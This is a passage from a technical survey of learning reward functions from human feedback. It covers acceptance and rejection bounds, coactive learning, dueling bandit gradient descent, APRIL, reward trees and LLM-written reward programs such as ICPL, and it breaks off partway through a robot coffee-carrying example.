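The learner can infer from an acceptance that, under the true reward, no other policy in the task beats the proposal by more than ε. The current hypothesis, the centre of the ellipsoid, already satisfies this condition because the proposal is the best policy under it. An acceptance therefore can't rule out that hypothesis or guarantee any reduction in the ellipsoid's volume. The proof doesn't need a reduction after an acceptance, since only rejections count towards the bound.

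The bound limits how many rejections there will be, but not when they come. A long run of acceptances may only mean that the tasks were similar. The robot could cross the flat by the detour a thousand times without a rejection and still have the wrong sign for the kitchen. Suppose a new task offers one route entirely through the kitchen and another that avoids both the kitchen and the rug but incurs an extra penalty of 0.1. The robot would choose the kitchen, with a loss of 0.2, and the person would reject it.

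For the same reason, an agent that makes few mistakes has not necessarily identified the reward. Amin and colleagues prove that the two coincide only in the extreme case where the agent could never make another mistake in any possible task. Each of its weights would then be within ε of the true one. An agent that can choose the task reward but not the environment can in principle recover the weights, but it does so less accurately when its options are more alike. If all options have the same features, it learns nothing.

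### Demonstrations that are single runs

The figure of 270 rejections applies when the person can judge a whole policy and demonstrate another, including how often it visits each state. People usually watch one run and demonstrate one run in response. Amin and colleagues make three changes to the method to handle this case.

The total reward from a single run depends partly on luck, so it can't show whether the policy was good. The person therefore checks individual actions and rejects any that is worse than the best action in the same state by more than ε. The person then demonstrates from the state where the agent went wrong, because a demonstration from the start of the task might never reach that state and might earn less than the agent's run. One demonstration is too noisy to justify a cut, so the agent collects a batch of mistakes and makes one cut using the averages.

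The bound on mistakes is then of order (d²/ε²) × log(d/(δε)), where δ is the tolerated chance that the bound fails. Ignoring the logarithm, halving ε quadruples the bound, whereas with complete demonstrations it only added a constant. The agent also keeps the same hypothesis while it fills a batch, so the person may have to correct the same mistake many times before the agent improves.

### Returning something slightly better

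Many people can improve a proposal but couldn't produce the best one. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, ask the user only for an improvement. Suppose a search engine shows results A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D. The engine infers that the user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C, though some other order may be better still.

The learning rule, which they call the preference perceptron, is very simple. The agent starts with all its weights at zero and proposes the object that scores highest under its current weights w. When the user returns another object, the agent updates

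w ← w + φ(returned) − φ(proposed)

where φ lists an object's features. If the user returns the proposal unchanged, the difference is zero and the weights stay the same, so acceptance again teaches the agent nothing.

A user is strictly α-informative if every correction closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the proposal and the best object. If the proposal is worth 4 to the user and the best object is worth 10, a user with α = 0.5 has to return something worth at least 7. Real users will sometimes fall short, and the amount by which they miss the requirement in round t is the slack, ξ_t. The agent doesn't need to know α or the slack. If the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, the average regret after T rounds is at most

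(ξ₁ + … + ξ_T)/(αT) + 2/(α√T)

The proof compares the length of the weight vector w with its dot product with the true weights. The proposal had the highest score under w, so the update has no positive component along w. The squared length of w then grows by at most 4 per round, and after T rounds its length is at most 2√T. The dot product of w with the true weights equals the sum of the user's improvements. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the improvements add up to at most 2√T. Dividing this bound by α gives a bound on regret.

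With no slack and α = 1, the bound on average regret after 10,000 rounds is 0.02. With α = 0.1, it would take a million rounds to reach the same bound. In a simulation with search data, regret at α = 0.1 was much less than ten times the regret at α = 1, because the simulated user's corrections were often better than α required.

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a lower bound of order 1/√T, which matches the upper bound's dependence on T. They prove it only for α = 1, so it doesn't show that the factor 1/α is unavoidable. Unlike most applications, the construction also gives every round a feature that has never come up before, so nothing the agent learned earlier helps.

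They also checked whether clicks can be used to improve a list of results, using recordings of 16 students who searched Google for the answers to ten questions. They took the first list each student saw and moved every result the student had clicked to the top. Five assessors judged the relevance of the results. The new list was better in about 60% of cases, worse in about 10% and equally good in the rest. Clicks were still informative for students who were shown Google's top ten in reverse order without being told. This supports the assumption that ordinary behaviour can stand in for explicit corrections, at least in web search. But the assessors' relevance judgments are only a proxy for what the students wanted, and the study did not test whether an agent learns from real users over time.

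### Total regret that stops growing

A regret bound of order 1/√T per round still allows total regret to grow like √T. Later research removed this growth in a closely related problem called online inverse linear optimization, or contextual recommendation. In each round, the agent recommends an option from a menu and then sees which option the person chooses from the same menu, much as a medical resident proposes a treatment before the attending physician decides. The regret is the total amount by which the recommendations fall short of the person's choices, judged by the person's own standard.

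Gollapudi and colleagues achieved a total of order d log T using centres of gravity. They also explain that an ellipsoid argument that counts rejections is not enough here, because it shows only that the agent will soon make a small mistake, and a large one can still follow. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) reached the same order with a method whose computation per round does not grow over time. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) simplified this method to something close to the preference perceptron. The agent adds up the differences between returned and proposed options, as before, but gives less weight to directions that earlier differences have already covered.

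In September 2026, the bounds for efficient methods stopped depending on T, the number of rounds. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proved a bound of order d on the total shortfall. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main proof from a single prompt. The same month, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowered the bound to order √d, the best possible, but with a constant of about two million and no proof that the method runs in a reasonable time. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) then achieved a bound of less than 13√d with an efficient method. With five features, this keeps the total shortfall below about 29, when a single recommendation can fall short by at most 2.

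Gupta and colleagues' agent keeps a single guess of the weights and a matrix that records how much it has learned in each direction. It moves the guess in long steps in unexplored directions and short steps in familiar ones. When the guess has moved far enough from where it was when the agent made an entry in the matrix, the agent cancels that entry. Unlike the ellipsoid method, the agent doesn't keep a region of plausible weights, and it never rules any weights out.

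Cai and colleagues point out that this works even if the person doesn't choose the best option, as long as each choice is at least as good as the recommendation and regret is measured against what the person chose. This makes the result useful for coactive learning. A strictly α-informative user closes at least a fraction α of the gap between each recommendation and the best option, so the total regret against the best options is below 13√d/α. With five features, this improves on the perceptron's bound after about 200 rounds. It doesn't contradict the lower bound of Shivaswamy and Joachims, because their construction has as many features as rounds, and √d/T equals 1/√T when d = T.

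Without a minimum α, corrections can be nearly useless. Gollapudi and colleagues studied an agent that recommends two options to a person, who then picks any option at least as good as both. They found cases where every agent's regret against the best option grows exponentially with the number of features, up to a limit set by the number of rounds.

A limit on total regret limits the number of shortfalls above ε, but not the number of imperfect proposals, since an endless series of ever smaller shortfalls can have a finite sum. On the scale that Amin and colleagues use, Gupta and colleagues' method keeps the total loss below about 13d, so there can be at most about 13d/ε rejections. With ε = 0.1, this bound is lower than the ellipsoid bound once there are more than about a dozen features. For a very small ε, the ellipsoid bound is lower because it grows only with log(1/ε).

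### Mistaken people and missing features

All the bounds without slack assume that the person never returns something worse than the proposal. One such error can make the ellipsoid method cut away the true weights. The agent then has no reliable way to recover them, although the new ellipsoid drawn around the remaining region may happen to include them.

Rejecting a proposal that was good enough does less harm. If the demonstration is still slightly better, the cut keeps the true weights. But it may pass so close to them that the remaining volume has no guaranteed minimum, so the number of rejections is no longer bounded. The bounds on total regret still hold because they don't depend on a threshold.

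Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*, allows the person to choose badly in any round. Let D be the total amount by which the person's choices fall short of the best ones. The agent's total regret against the person's choices is of order √d + d^(1/4) × √D, and the agent doesn't need to know D. If the person makes errors at a steady rate, the agent's average regret still falls towards zero, so it ends up doing about as well as the person.

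Regret measured against the best options includes all of D, the person's total error, and Sakaue shows with a small example that no method can always avoid this. Suppose the options are −1, 0 and 1, and the person always picks 0. The person might really want 1 or −1, and the choices look the same in both cases. Whatever the agent does, its expected regret is as large as D in at least one case.

People also overlook bad proposals. Amin and colleagues suggest that a shortfall the person doesn't notice should not count as a mistake. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid annoying the person, but not if the damage is hidden or appears later. In coactive learning, an overlooked shortfall counts in full. If the user returns a proposal unchanged although the best object is worth g more, the slack is αg. Dividing by α adds g to the bound on total regret, so the guarantee weakens as the user overlooks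 more.

The remaining assumptions are that the agent knows the relevant features and that the reward is linear in them. Learning a separate reward for each state satisfies both assumptions but makes d very large. A short list of features gives much better bounds but may leave out something the person cares about. Suppose the person minds the rug only when the robot's wheels are dirty, and the only feature is time on the rug. The person will demonstrate the detour when the wheels are dirty and the direct route when they are clean, and no single weight fits both. The proof that the rejections eventually stop then no longer applies, and they may continue as long as the wheels keep changing between clean and dirty.

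Shivaswamy and Joachims tested a milder version of this problem with relevance ratings that no linear reward could fit exactly. The perceptron's average regret fell but levelled off above zero. For most of the run it was still lower than a standard ranking method's, and the perceptron took about 30 minutes to run, compared with 20 hours for the ranking method. Adding features, such as one for being on the rug with dirty wheels, can fix the model if the designer knows what is missing. Sakaue's simplified method also works with kernels, which let the agent use a very large set of combined features without listing them. The bound then depends on how varied the differences between proposals and choices are, so a richer reward model may still need many more corrections.

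## Returning to the last accepted state

Unlike a demonstration or correction, a bare rejection doesn't show the agent a better option, so the simplest response is to return to the last accepted state and try a different change. This is a form of local search, in which an agent keeps one current solution and tests small changes to it. In the simplest version, the agent keeps no record of rejected proposals, but it can also learn from them.

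### Dueling bandit gradient descent

Search engine users rarely rate a page of results, but their clicks can show which of two rankings they prefer. The engine mixes results from both rankings into one list and checks which ranking's results get more clicks. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) presents a learning method built on such comparisons, called dueling bandit gradient descent. The duels are the comparisons, which the agent uses to estimate the gradient, the direction of steepest improvement.

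The engine ranks pages using a vector of weights, w. For each query:

1. The agent draws a random direction u of length 1 and forms the candidate w′ = w + δu.
2. The user compares the results of w with those of w′.
3. If the candidate wins, the agent updates w ← w + γu. If it loses, w stays the same.

Whenever a step would leave the permitted region, the agent uses the nearest point inside it. The first step size, δ, sets how different the candidate is, and the second, γ, sets how far the agent moves after a win. A single answer may be wrong, so γ is usually much smaller than δ. In Yue and Joachims's web search experiments, the best values were δ = 1 and γ = 0.01.

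The agent makes progress because candidates in better directions win more often. Suppose a candidate in direction u wins 60% of the time and one in the opposite direction wins 40%. The agent is equally likely to try either, so on average it takes three steps along u for every two in the opposite direction. Over all directions, the expected step follows the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the candidate's chance of winning.

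After a win, the agent ends up between the old weights and the candidate, at a point the user has never judged. This is safe if value is a concave function of the weights, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points. In that case, if the candidate really is better than the old weights, so is every point between them.

### Five rounds with two settings

Suppose a household robot has two settings, speed and distance from furniture, each on a scale centred on 0. The person's ideal is (0.6, 0.4), and the person always prefers settings closer to it. The robot starts at (0, 0) with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.2.

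| Round | Direction | Candidate | Current distance from ideal | Candidate's distance | Answer | Settings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−0.3, −0.4) | 0.72 | 1.20 | Reject | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.72 | 0.22 | Accept | (0.16, 0.12) |
| 3 | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.46, −0.28) | 0.52 | 0.69 | Reject | (0.16, 0.12) |
| 4 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−0.14, −0.28) | 0.52 | 1.00 | Reject | (0.16, 0.12) |
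| 5 | (1, 0) | (0.66, 0.12) | 0.52 | 0.29 | Accept | (0.36, 0.12) |

After five rounds the robot is 0.37 from the ideal, about half the original distance. The candidate in round 2 was closer than that, but the robot took only a short step towards it. In round 4 the robot tried the direction the person had already rejected in round 1. Random draws rarely repeat a direction exactly, but near repeats are common with only two settings, and nothing in the method prevents them.

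Improvements also become rarer as the robot gets closer to the ideal. The share of directions that lead to a better candidate falls from 39% at the start to 26% after round 5. Once the robot is within 0.25 of the ideal, every candidate overshoots and the person rejects them all. A smaller δ would let the robot get closer, but the person would then have to compare options that are harder to tell apart. Having more settings also makes improvements rarer. With 50 settings and the same starting distance, fewer than 1% of directions would lead to a better candidate at δ = 0.5.

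### The regret bound and its assumptions

Yue and Joachims measure regret by what users would prefer. If 70% of users would prefer the best weights to the current ones, and 80% would prefer them to the candidate, the regret for that round is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Each figure is the excess over 50%, the share that an equally good option would get. Because the candidate is included, trying out bad directions adds to the regret.

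The expected total regret after T queries is at most

2λ × T^(3/4) × √(26RdL)

where d is the number of weights, R is the radius of a ball that contains all permitted weights, and L limits how fast users' preferences can change as the weights change. The factor λ is above 1 and approaches 1 as T grows. The proof assumes that:

- the permitted weights form a convex region, so that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it
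- the value of the weights is strictly concave, so there is a single peak, and it never changes abruptly
- the chance that an option wins depends only on the difference in value, through a smooth curve such as the logistic one
- each comparison is independent of the others.

As with HELiX, halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many queries. Suppose there are five weights, R = 1, and users choose by the logistic model with a value that changes by at most 1 per unit of weight. The bound then falls below 1, the highest regret possible, only after about 21,000 queries, and reaches 0.1 after about 170 million.

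In simulations with 50 weights and five value functions, average regret at the best step sizes ranged from 0.30 to 0.76, compared with about 1 for randomly chosen weights. Yue and Joachims also simulated users of a web search engine with 367 weights. After ten million comparisons, and without any relevance labels, the rankings scored 0.596 on a standard quality measure with a maximum of 1. A ranking method that learned from relevance labels for individual documents scored 0.612.

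The web search simulation broke several of the assumptions, as Yue and Joachims acknowledged. Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2019), in *Optimizing Ranking Models in an Online Setting*, proved that the bound can never apply to ordinary linear ranking. Doubling all the weights doubles every page's score and leaves the order unchanged, so there is no single best set of weights. Shrinking two sets of weights towards zero brings them arbitrarily close together, but their rankings still differ as much as before, so the value isn't smooth. The thesis *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020) restricts this conclusion to deterministic rankings and leaves open whether rankings with a random element could satisfy the assumptions. The assumptions are reasonable for the robot's two settings, because the person has one ideal and likes settings less the further they are from it.

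### Using the direction that lost

A rejected direction still contains information. In the first round of the example, the person rejected (−0.6, −0.8), and the opposite direction would have led almost straight to the ideal. Dueling bandit gradient descent does not use this information when it draws the next direction.

*Efficient Exploration of Gradient Space for Online Learning to Rank* (Wang, Langley and colleagues, 2018) added a short memory of recent directions and how well they did. The agent picks out the worst of these and draws new directions only at right angles to them. It discards old directions because a direction that was bad from one starting point may be good from another. This sped up learning on five public benchmarks, especially in the early stages.

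But searching at right angles to each losing direction also excludes its opposite. After the first round of the example, the robot could try only (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the person would reject both. This matters much less with hundreds of weights, where many other directions remain.

The agent can use the opposite direction by testing both sides at once. In *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* by Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), the agent compares w + δu with w − δu and moves towards the winner, so it moves every round. The bound on total regret also grows like T^(3/4), but it holds even when the person's preferences change from round to round. In that case, it compares the agent with the best single choice for the whole period. If the loss is smooth and has a minimum amount of curvature everywhere, a more elaborate version reduces the growth to about √T. Halving the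 average regret then takes about four times as many rounds instead of 16 times as many. The agent has to know how quickly the person's choices become more reliable as two nearly equal options move apart.

Other recent research drops the assumption of a single peak. El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, study an agent that moves all the way to an accepted candidate and otherwise stays where it is. With several peaks, they can guarantee only that the agent reaches places where the ground is nearly flat, which may be a minor peak. If the person is right with probability at least ½ + p in every comparison, the number of comparisons needed to get the average slope down to ε grows in proportion to

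k / (p²ε²)

where k is the number of independent directions that affect the person's judgement. A change that the person doesn't care about has no effect on the answer, so a robot with 100 settings, of which only three matter, needs no more comparisons than a robot with three. It doesn't have to know which three they are, but the step size in the proof does depend on k.

Comparing policies doesn't always require asking people a new question. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) applies local search to language models and uses recorded preferences to judge each change. A nearby policy counts as better if it makes the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The same recorded preferences can therefore guide many steps.

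### APRIL keeps every ranking

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) returns to the best policy so far when the expert rejects a new one, but keeps the result of every comparison. It was intended for swarm robotics, where an expert can't specify a reward for a single robot or demonstrate what it should do, but can recognise better behaviour. In each round, the robot demonstrates a policy and the expert compares it with the best one so far. The robot uses all the results, including those where the new policy lost, to estimate the value of policies it hasn't tried.

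The robot first groups similar sensor and motor readings. It describes a trajectory by a vector u, the share of time spent in each group, and estimates the trajectory's value as w · u. A ranking support vector machine sets the weights w by minimizing their size plus a penalty for each pair in which the preferred trajectory scores less than 1 above the other.

Akrour and colleagues chose to learn the value of behaviour because a small change to a neural network can completely change what a robot does. For example, a slight tendency to turn left instead of right at an obstacle may take the robot somewhere else. The value of a policy is then not a smooth function of the network's parameters, although dueling bandit gradient descent would require it to be.

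The robot could simply demonstrate the policy with the highest estimated value. However, the fitted weights are zero for any kind of situation it has never been in, so it would have no reason to explore. APRIL instead considers all the weights that agree with the rankings so far and looks for the trajectory with the highest expected utility of selection:

EUS(u) = average over w of max(w · u, w · u_best)

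Suppose two sets of weights are equally probable and the best policy so far is worth 5 under both. Policy A is worth 6 under both, so its score is 6. Policy B is worth 9 under one and 1 under the other, so its average value is only 5. But the robot can go back to the old policy if the expert rejects B, so B's score is (9 + 5)/2 = 7, and APRIL would demonstrate B rather than A.

Being able to return to the last accepted state therefore makes risky proposals worthwhile. The formula leaves out any harm done by the demonstration itself, which is acceptable in a simulator but not when a robot could break something or a patient could be hurt.

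Averaging over all the weights is too hard with many features, so APRIL fits the model twice for each new trajectory, once as if the expert preferred it and once as if the expert rejected it. The score adds the new trajectory's value under the first fit to the old one's value under the second. Each value counts for more when the assumed answer is more consistent with the earlier rankings. For a policy whose results vary, the robot averages the score over several simulated runs.

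Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two standard simulated problems, with a program in place of the expert:

- In the mountain-car problem, a car has to reach the top of a hill. The program preferred the trajectory that got there sooner, or that came closer to the top if neither got there within 1,000 time steps. The policy was a small neural network with 37 parameters.
- In the cancer-treatment problem, the policy chose a drug dose for each of 12 months. The program preferred the trajectory with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end. This policy had 397 parameters.

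In both the car and cancer treatment problems, APRIL took about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy after seven rounds on average for the car and in the second round for the cancer treatment. CMA-ES, a general-purpose search method that doesn't model the expert's preferences, did not catch up within the rounds tested. The results are averages over 101 runs.

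These results are encouraging because fifteen yes-or-no answers contain at most 15 bits of information, which is very little for choosing among networks with hundreds of parameters. But the results are early. The problems had only two input variables each, and the simulated expert never made a mistake. The random noise in the cancer problem affected the patient's condition, not the rankings. Akrour and colleagues left studying the effect of wrong rankings and proving that the method converges to future work.

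### When reward trees locked in early mistakes

An agent can keep all the evidence and still fail if it revises its hypothesis badly. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) represents the reward as a tree of simple tests so that people can read it. For an aircraft, the first test might be whether its altitude is below 50. Further tests divide each branch until it ends in a leaf with a fixed reward.

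People compare pairs of trajectories, and the algorithm estimates the value of each whole trajectory from all the comparisons. It then sets each leaf's reward to an average of these values, giving more weight to trajectories that spent longer in that leaf. After new comparisons, the original method recalculated the values and added tests to the existing tree, up to a maximum number of leaves.

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) found in *Reward Learning with Trees* that this locked the agent into poor early solutions. They changed the method to restart from a single leaf after each update and grow a new tree from all the preferences collected so far. The trees still tended to stabilise, because each new batch of preferences was small compared with the number already collected.

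A poor split in an early tree can make later trees worse. Suppose the first few comparisons all pit fast, low flights against slow, high ones, and the person prefers the high ones for safety. Speed and altitude explain these preferences equally well, and the algorithm happens to put a test for speed at the top. Later comparisons show that only altitude matters. A tree grown from the old one still divides flights by speed first, so it needs a separate test for altitude on each side. This uses up leaves and reduces the data available for estimating each reward. A new tree can avoid this by putting altitude at the top.

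Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, evaluated the rebuilt trees on three simulated flying tasks, with 1,000 artificial preferences over 200 trajectories. They measured normalised regret, using an agent with direct access to the true reward as a stand-in for the best policy. With the better of two rules for choosing tests, the trees' median regret was 12%, 4% and 5% on the three tasks. With neural networks as the reward model, it was 0%, −3% and 1%, where a negative figure means the agent did slightly better than the one with the true reward. Rebuilding works well enough to compete with neural networks, but these figures don't isolate its effect, because the 2022 and 2023 versions also differ from the original in other ways.

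The lock-in came from the starting point of each revision, not from missing evidence, since both versions of the tree method used every past comparison. Going back to an earlier hypothesis and discarding evidence are separate decisions. Dueling bandit gradient descent goes back and discards the comparison. APRIL goes back to its best policy but keeps the comparison, while the rebuilt trees keep the comparisons and discard the hypothesis. A developer can likewise return a language model to an earlier checkpoint and keep the ratings gathered since, or show a language model the reward programs that a person has rejected.

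If an agent remembers that a direction was bad, that judgment holds only near the weights where the user made the comparison. Oosterhuis and de Rijke describe a version of dueling bandit gradient descent that reused old clicks to choose its candidates. It learned faster at first, but later research found that bias from the old data drastically reduced its performance in the long run. APRIL and the reward trees instead record which of two complete trajectories the person preferred. This record remains valid however much the agent's hypothesis changes, as long as the person's preferences stay the same.

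### Human-judged Markov chains

In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Sanborn and Griffiths also keep the current state after a rejection, but their aim is to map everything a person associates with a category, such as the shapes that count as a giraffe. The computer shows the current shape and a random variation, and the person picks the one that belongs to the category. If people choose the new shape x* over the current shape x with probability p(x*)/(p(x*) + p(x)), the sequence of current shapes converges to the distribution p. This is the logistic model with β = 1 and the logarithm of p as the reward. A shape that is twice as probable as another will come up twice as often in the long run, so the chain keeps leaving the best example instead of settling on it. A rejected proposal counts as another appearance of the current shape, so the method uses rejections without remembering them.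 To test the method, Sanborn and Griffiths taught 50 people to recognise farmed fish by their height and used the chains to recover what they had learned. They excluded ten people, eight of them because chains with different starting points never crossed. For the other 40, the average heights matched the training well, but the spread tended to be too wide. *Gibbs Sampling with People* points out that the method is slow, since each answer provides little information and each proposal is close to the last.

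### When the person accepts something worse

In dueling bandit gradient descent, a mistaken rejection wastes one round, while a mistaken acceptance moves the method the wrong way. If the person in the robot example had accepted the first candidate, the robot would have moved to (−0.12, −0.16), and its distance from the ideal would have grown from 0.72 to 0.91. A correct acceptance in the opposite direction would then have brought it back to where it started. The regret bound allows for such errors, provided that they follow the assumed pattern and the better option wins more than half the time. The method is more forgiving than deleting hypotheses or cutting an ellipsoid, because it does not keep past answers and a wrong one affects only one step.

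An agent that moves all the way to each accepted candidate can lose more from a wrong answer. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues reduce this risk by asking about the same pair several times and taking a vote weighted by confidence. If each answer is right 60% of the time and all count equally, a majority of 25 is right about 85% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Near a peak, the options are almost equally good and the answers less reliable, so the agent needs more votes to make a smaller gain. When they include this effect, the total number of comparisons grows like k²/ε⁴. Halving ε then takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times if the person is equally reliable everywhere.

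The agent that used votes was competitive with standard methods on six simulated movement tasks, even though the simulated person made several kinds of error. The theory assumes that repeated answers are independent, which is more plausible if they come from different people.

If the expert mistakenly accepts a worse policy in APRIL, it becomes the current best. A later good policy can replace it, but the false ranking stays in the data. The support vector machine can in principle override that ranking, but there are usually far fewer rankings than features, so some weights will fit all the rankings, including the false one. APRIL then no longer considers the true weights. Asking the expert to compare some of the earlier policies again could expose the error, but APRIL only compares a new policy with the current best.

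Reward trees also keep the false answer, but each new trajectory can appear in several comparisons, and the other comparisons may outweigh the false one. Because the algorithm rebuilds the tree after each update, a bad test caused by one wrong answer can disappear once there are more correct answers. In the flying tasks, the simulated person could be wrong in about 20% of comparisons before performance dropped significantly. Those errors were random and most common between trajectories of similar quality, where a wrong answer does the least harm.

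The human-judged Markov chains need people to choose the less typical example sometimes, so doing so is not a mistake. If people always chose the more typical one, the chain would climb to a peak of typicality and stay there, and the experimenter would learn nothing about the rest of the category. Perceptual errors, however, make the category look broader than it is, which Sanborn and Griffiths suggest is one reason their estimates of the fish heights were too spread out.

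## Rejected reward programs as negative examples

A reward function can also be a short program that a language model can write and revise. After a rejection, the agent can give the model the rejected program as a negative example. This method needs very few human answers because it draws on the model's extensive knowledge of programming and the task. But no formula describes how a rejection changes the next proposal, and the experiments don't establish whether the negative example helps.

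### Language models that write rewards

Researchers searched for reward programs by trial and selection before language models could write code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) notes that flexible searches of this kind needed many evaluations. Language models let researchers make better guesses about what to change.

Eureka, a system from 2023, established the usual loop. A language model reads the environment's source code and writes a batch of reward programs, each of which is used to train an agent. An automatic score ranks the agents. The model then receives the best program, with a summary of how each reward term changed during training, and writes the next batch. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) recount in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* that the resulting rewards outperformed those of human experts on most of the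 test tasks. The main limitation, they note, is that someone has to define the score first.

### How ICPL works

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ICPL*, replaced Eureka's score with a person's choices. The name stands for in-context preference learning. The language model learns only from what is in its prompt, and its own parameters stay the same. There are five rounds:

1. The model writes six reward programs. If any of them fail to run, it writes replacements.
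2. Each program trains an agent, and the system makes a video of the agent's behaviour.
3. The person picks the best and the worst video.
4. The two programs behind those videos go into the next prompt, one as a good example and the other as a bad example.

The prompt also includes the values each term of the two programs took during training, and the same values for the winners of earlier rounds. A second language model describes how each winner differs from the one before. Yu and colleagues add general advice, such as to rescale, rewrite or drop a term whose value hardly changes during training. They tell the model to modify the good example and not build on the bad one.

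The bad example stays in the prompt for only one round, and the four programs between it and the winner are never included. Each new batch builds on the latest winner, even if an earlier one was better. The person can return to an earlier winner only at the end, when choosing the best of the five winners.

Picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and picking the worst of the rest takes four. Over five rounds, with four more comparisons for the final choice, the total is 49. Each round has 30 possible answers, so each answer contains less than five bits of information. The last round's answer comes too late to influence any program, so the person's choices contribute at most 20 bits to the revisions. Everything else in the revisions comes from the model's knowledge, the environment code and the training records.

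### Results with simulated and human judges

Yu and colleagues first tested ICPL on nine simulated tasks, such as making a four-legged "ant" run or a robot hand turn an object. A program made the choices in place of a person, using the task's score, which was not given to the language model. The baselines were PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF, which each fit a neural reward model to comparisons. With 49 comparisons, these methods failed on most tasks. Even with 15,000, they scored below ICPL on all seven tasks that were not trivially easy. For the ant, ICPL scored 12.0 and the best baseline scored 8.5. ICPL also did about as well as a version of Eureka that used the task's score.

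These comparisons exaggerate the value of the feedback, because each ICPL experiment trains 30 agents and reports the best. When the model wrote 30 programs without feedback, the best one beat the baselines on all seven tasks, even when the baselines had 15,000 comparisons. Relative to this control, feedback raised the score by 29% for the ant and 40% for one robot hand, but by only 11% for a running humanoid and 5% for another hand.

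Five volunteers then replaced the simulated judge on five of the tasks. The ant scored 11.1, compared with 9.4 without feedback and 12.0 with the simulated judge. For the humanoid and the second hand, the volunteers' choices made almost no difference. The volunteers made mistakes because they had to judge speed from videos. In the first round, one volunteer chose a humanoid that scored 4.5 over one that scored 5.9 because the two ran in slightly different directions. That volunteer's picks still rose to 7.0 by the fifth round. A mistaken choice does little harm here if the chosen program is a reasonable starting point.

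The most interesting test was making a humanoid jump like a person, a task that had no score. Most programs produced a jump that began by lifting one leg. In the first round, the volunteer passed over such a jump and chose a robot that tried to use both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the result to the best jump from programs that the model had written without feedback. This is good evidence that a person can steer the search towards behavior that a simple score would not capture, although it comes from a single task. The process was also slow, with participants waiting several hours between choices and each experiment taking two or three days.

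### Does the bad example help?

Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to see which mattered. The table shows the seven harder tasks, and higher scores are better on all of them. The full prompt adds the training records of earlier winners and the descriptions of how they differ.

| Task | No feedback | Good example only | Good and bad examples | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 9.35 | 11.97 | 10.53 | 12.04 |
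| Humanoid | 8.31 | 8.21 | 9.42 | 9.23 |
| Shadow hand | 9.48 | 13.66 | 11.63 | 13.23 |
| Allegro hand | 23.88 | 25.39 | 23.74 | 25.03 |
| Cabinet | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.014 | −0.022 | −0.020 |
| Robot dog | −0.016 | −0.014 | −0.009 | −0.007 |

Adding the bad example improved the score on three tasks and lowered it on four. The largest gain was on the cabinet task, but the model also solved that task with no feedback, so the low score with only a good example may be due to chance. Each score is the best of five experiments, and results varied a lot between experiments, so the table doesn't show whether negative examples help or hurt. Yu and colleagues did not run the most direct test, which would have been to remove only the bad example from the full prompt.

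### Why this is not a Bayesian update

In the rug example, Bayes' rule determined how much probability each hypothesis lost after the rejection. ICPL has no list of hypotheses and no probabilities for them. Nothing formally excludes a rejected program, so the model can write it again, especially once the bad example has left the prompt. After the same rejection, a different model or a differently worded prompt could produce a different revision. HELiX also depends on a language model, but it compares actions under several explicit hypotheses.

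The label "bad example" is also relative, since the worst of six good programs gets the same label as the worst of six useless ones. A Bayesian agent with the logistic model could account for this and would also learn from the four programs between the best and the worst. ICPL has no posterior and stops after a fixed five rounds.

The reward program may not be the cause of a bad video, because reinforcement learning sometimes fails even with a good reward. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* by training agents with every combination of five reward programs and five random seeds. The choice of program accounted for about 96% of the variation in success when the task was to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, but only about 7% for a one-legged hopping robot. The estimates are rough, especially for the hopping robot, but they suggest that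 a rejection can be strong evidence against a program in one task and weak evidence in another.

### Which term was at fault?

Suppose a household robot has to carry a mug of coffee five metres to the sofa. A language model writes two reward programs:

```
A: 10*delivered + 1*progress - 4*spilled
B: 10*delivered + 2*progress - 2*spilled + 0.1*level
```

Here `delivered` is 1 on the step when the mug reaches the sofa, which ends the run. `progress` is the number of metres gained in a step, `spilled` is the amount of coffee lost, and `level` is 1 on every step when the mug is level. Delivery takes 50 steps, and a run can last up to 200.

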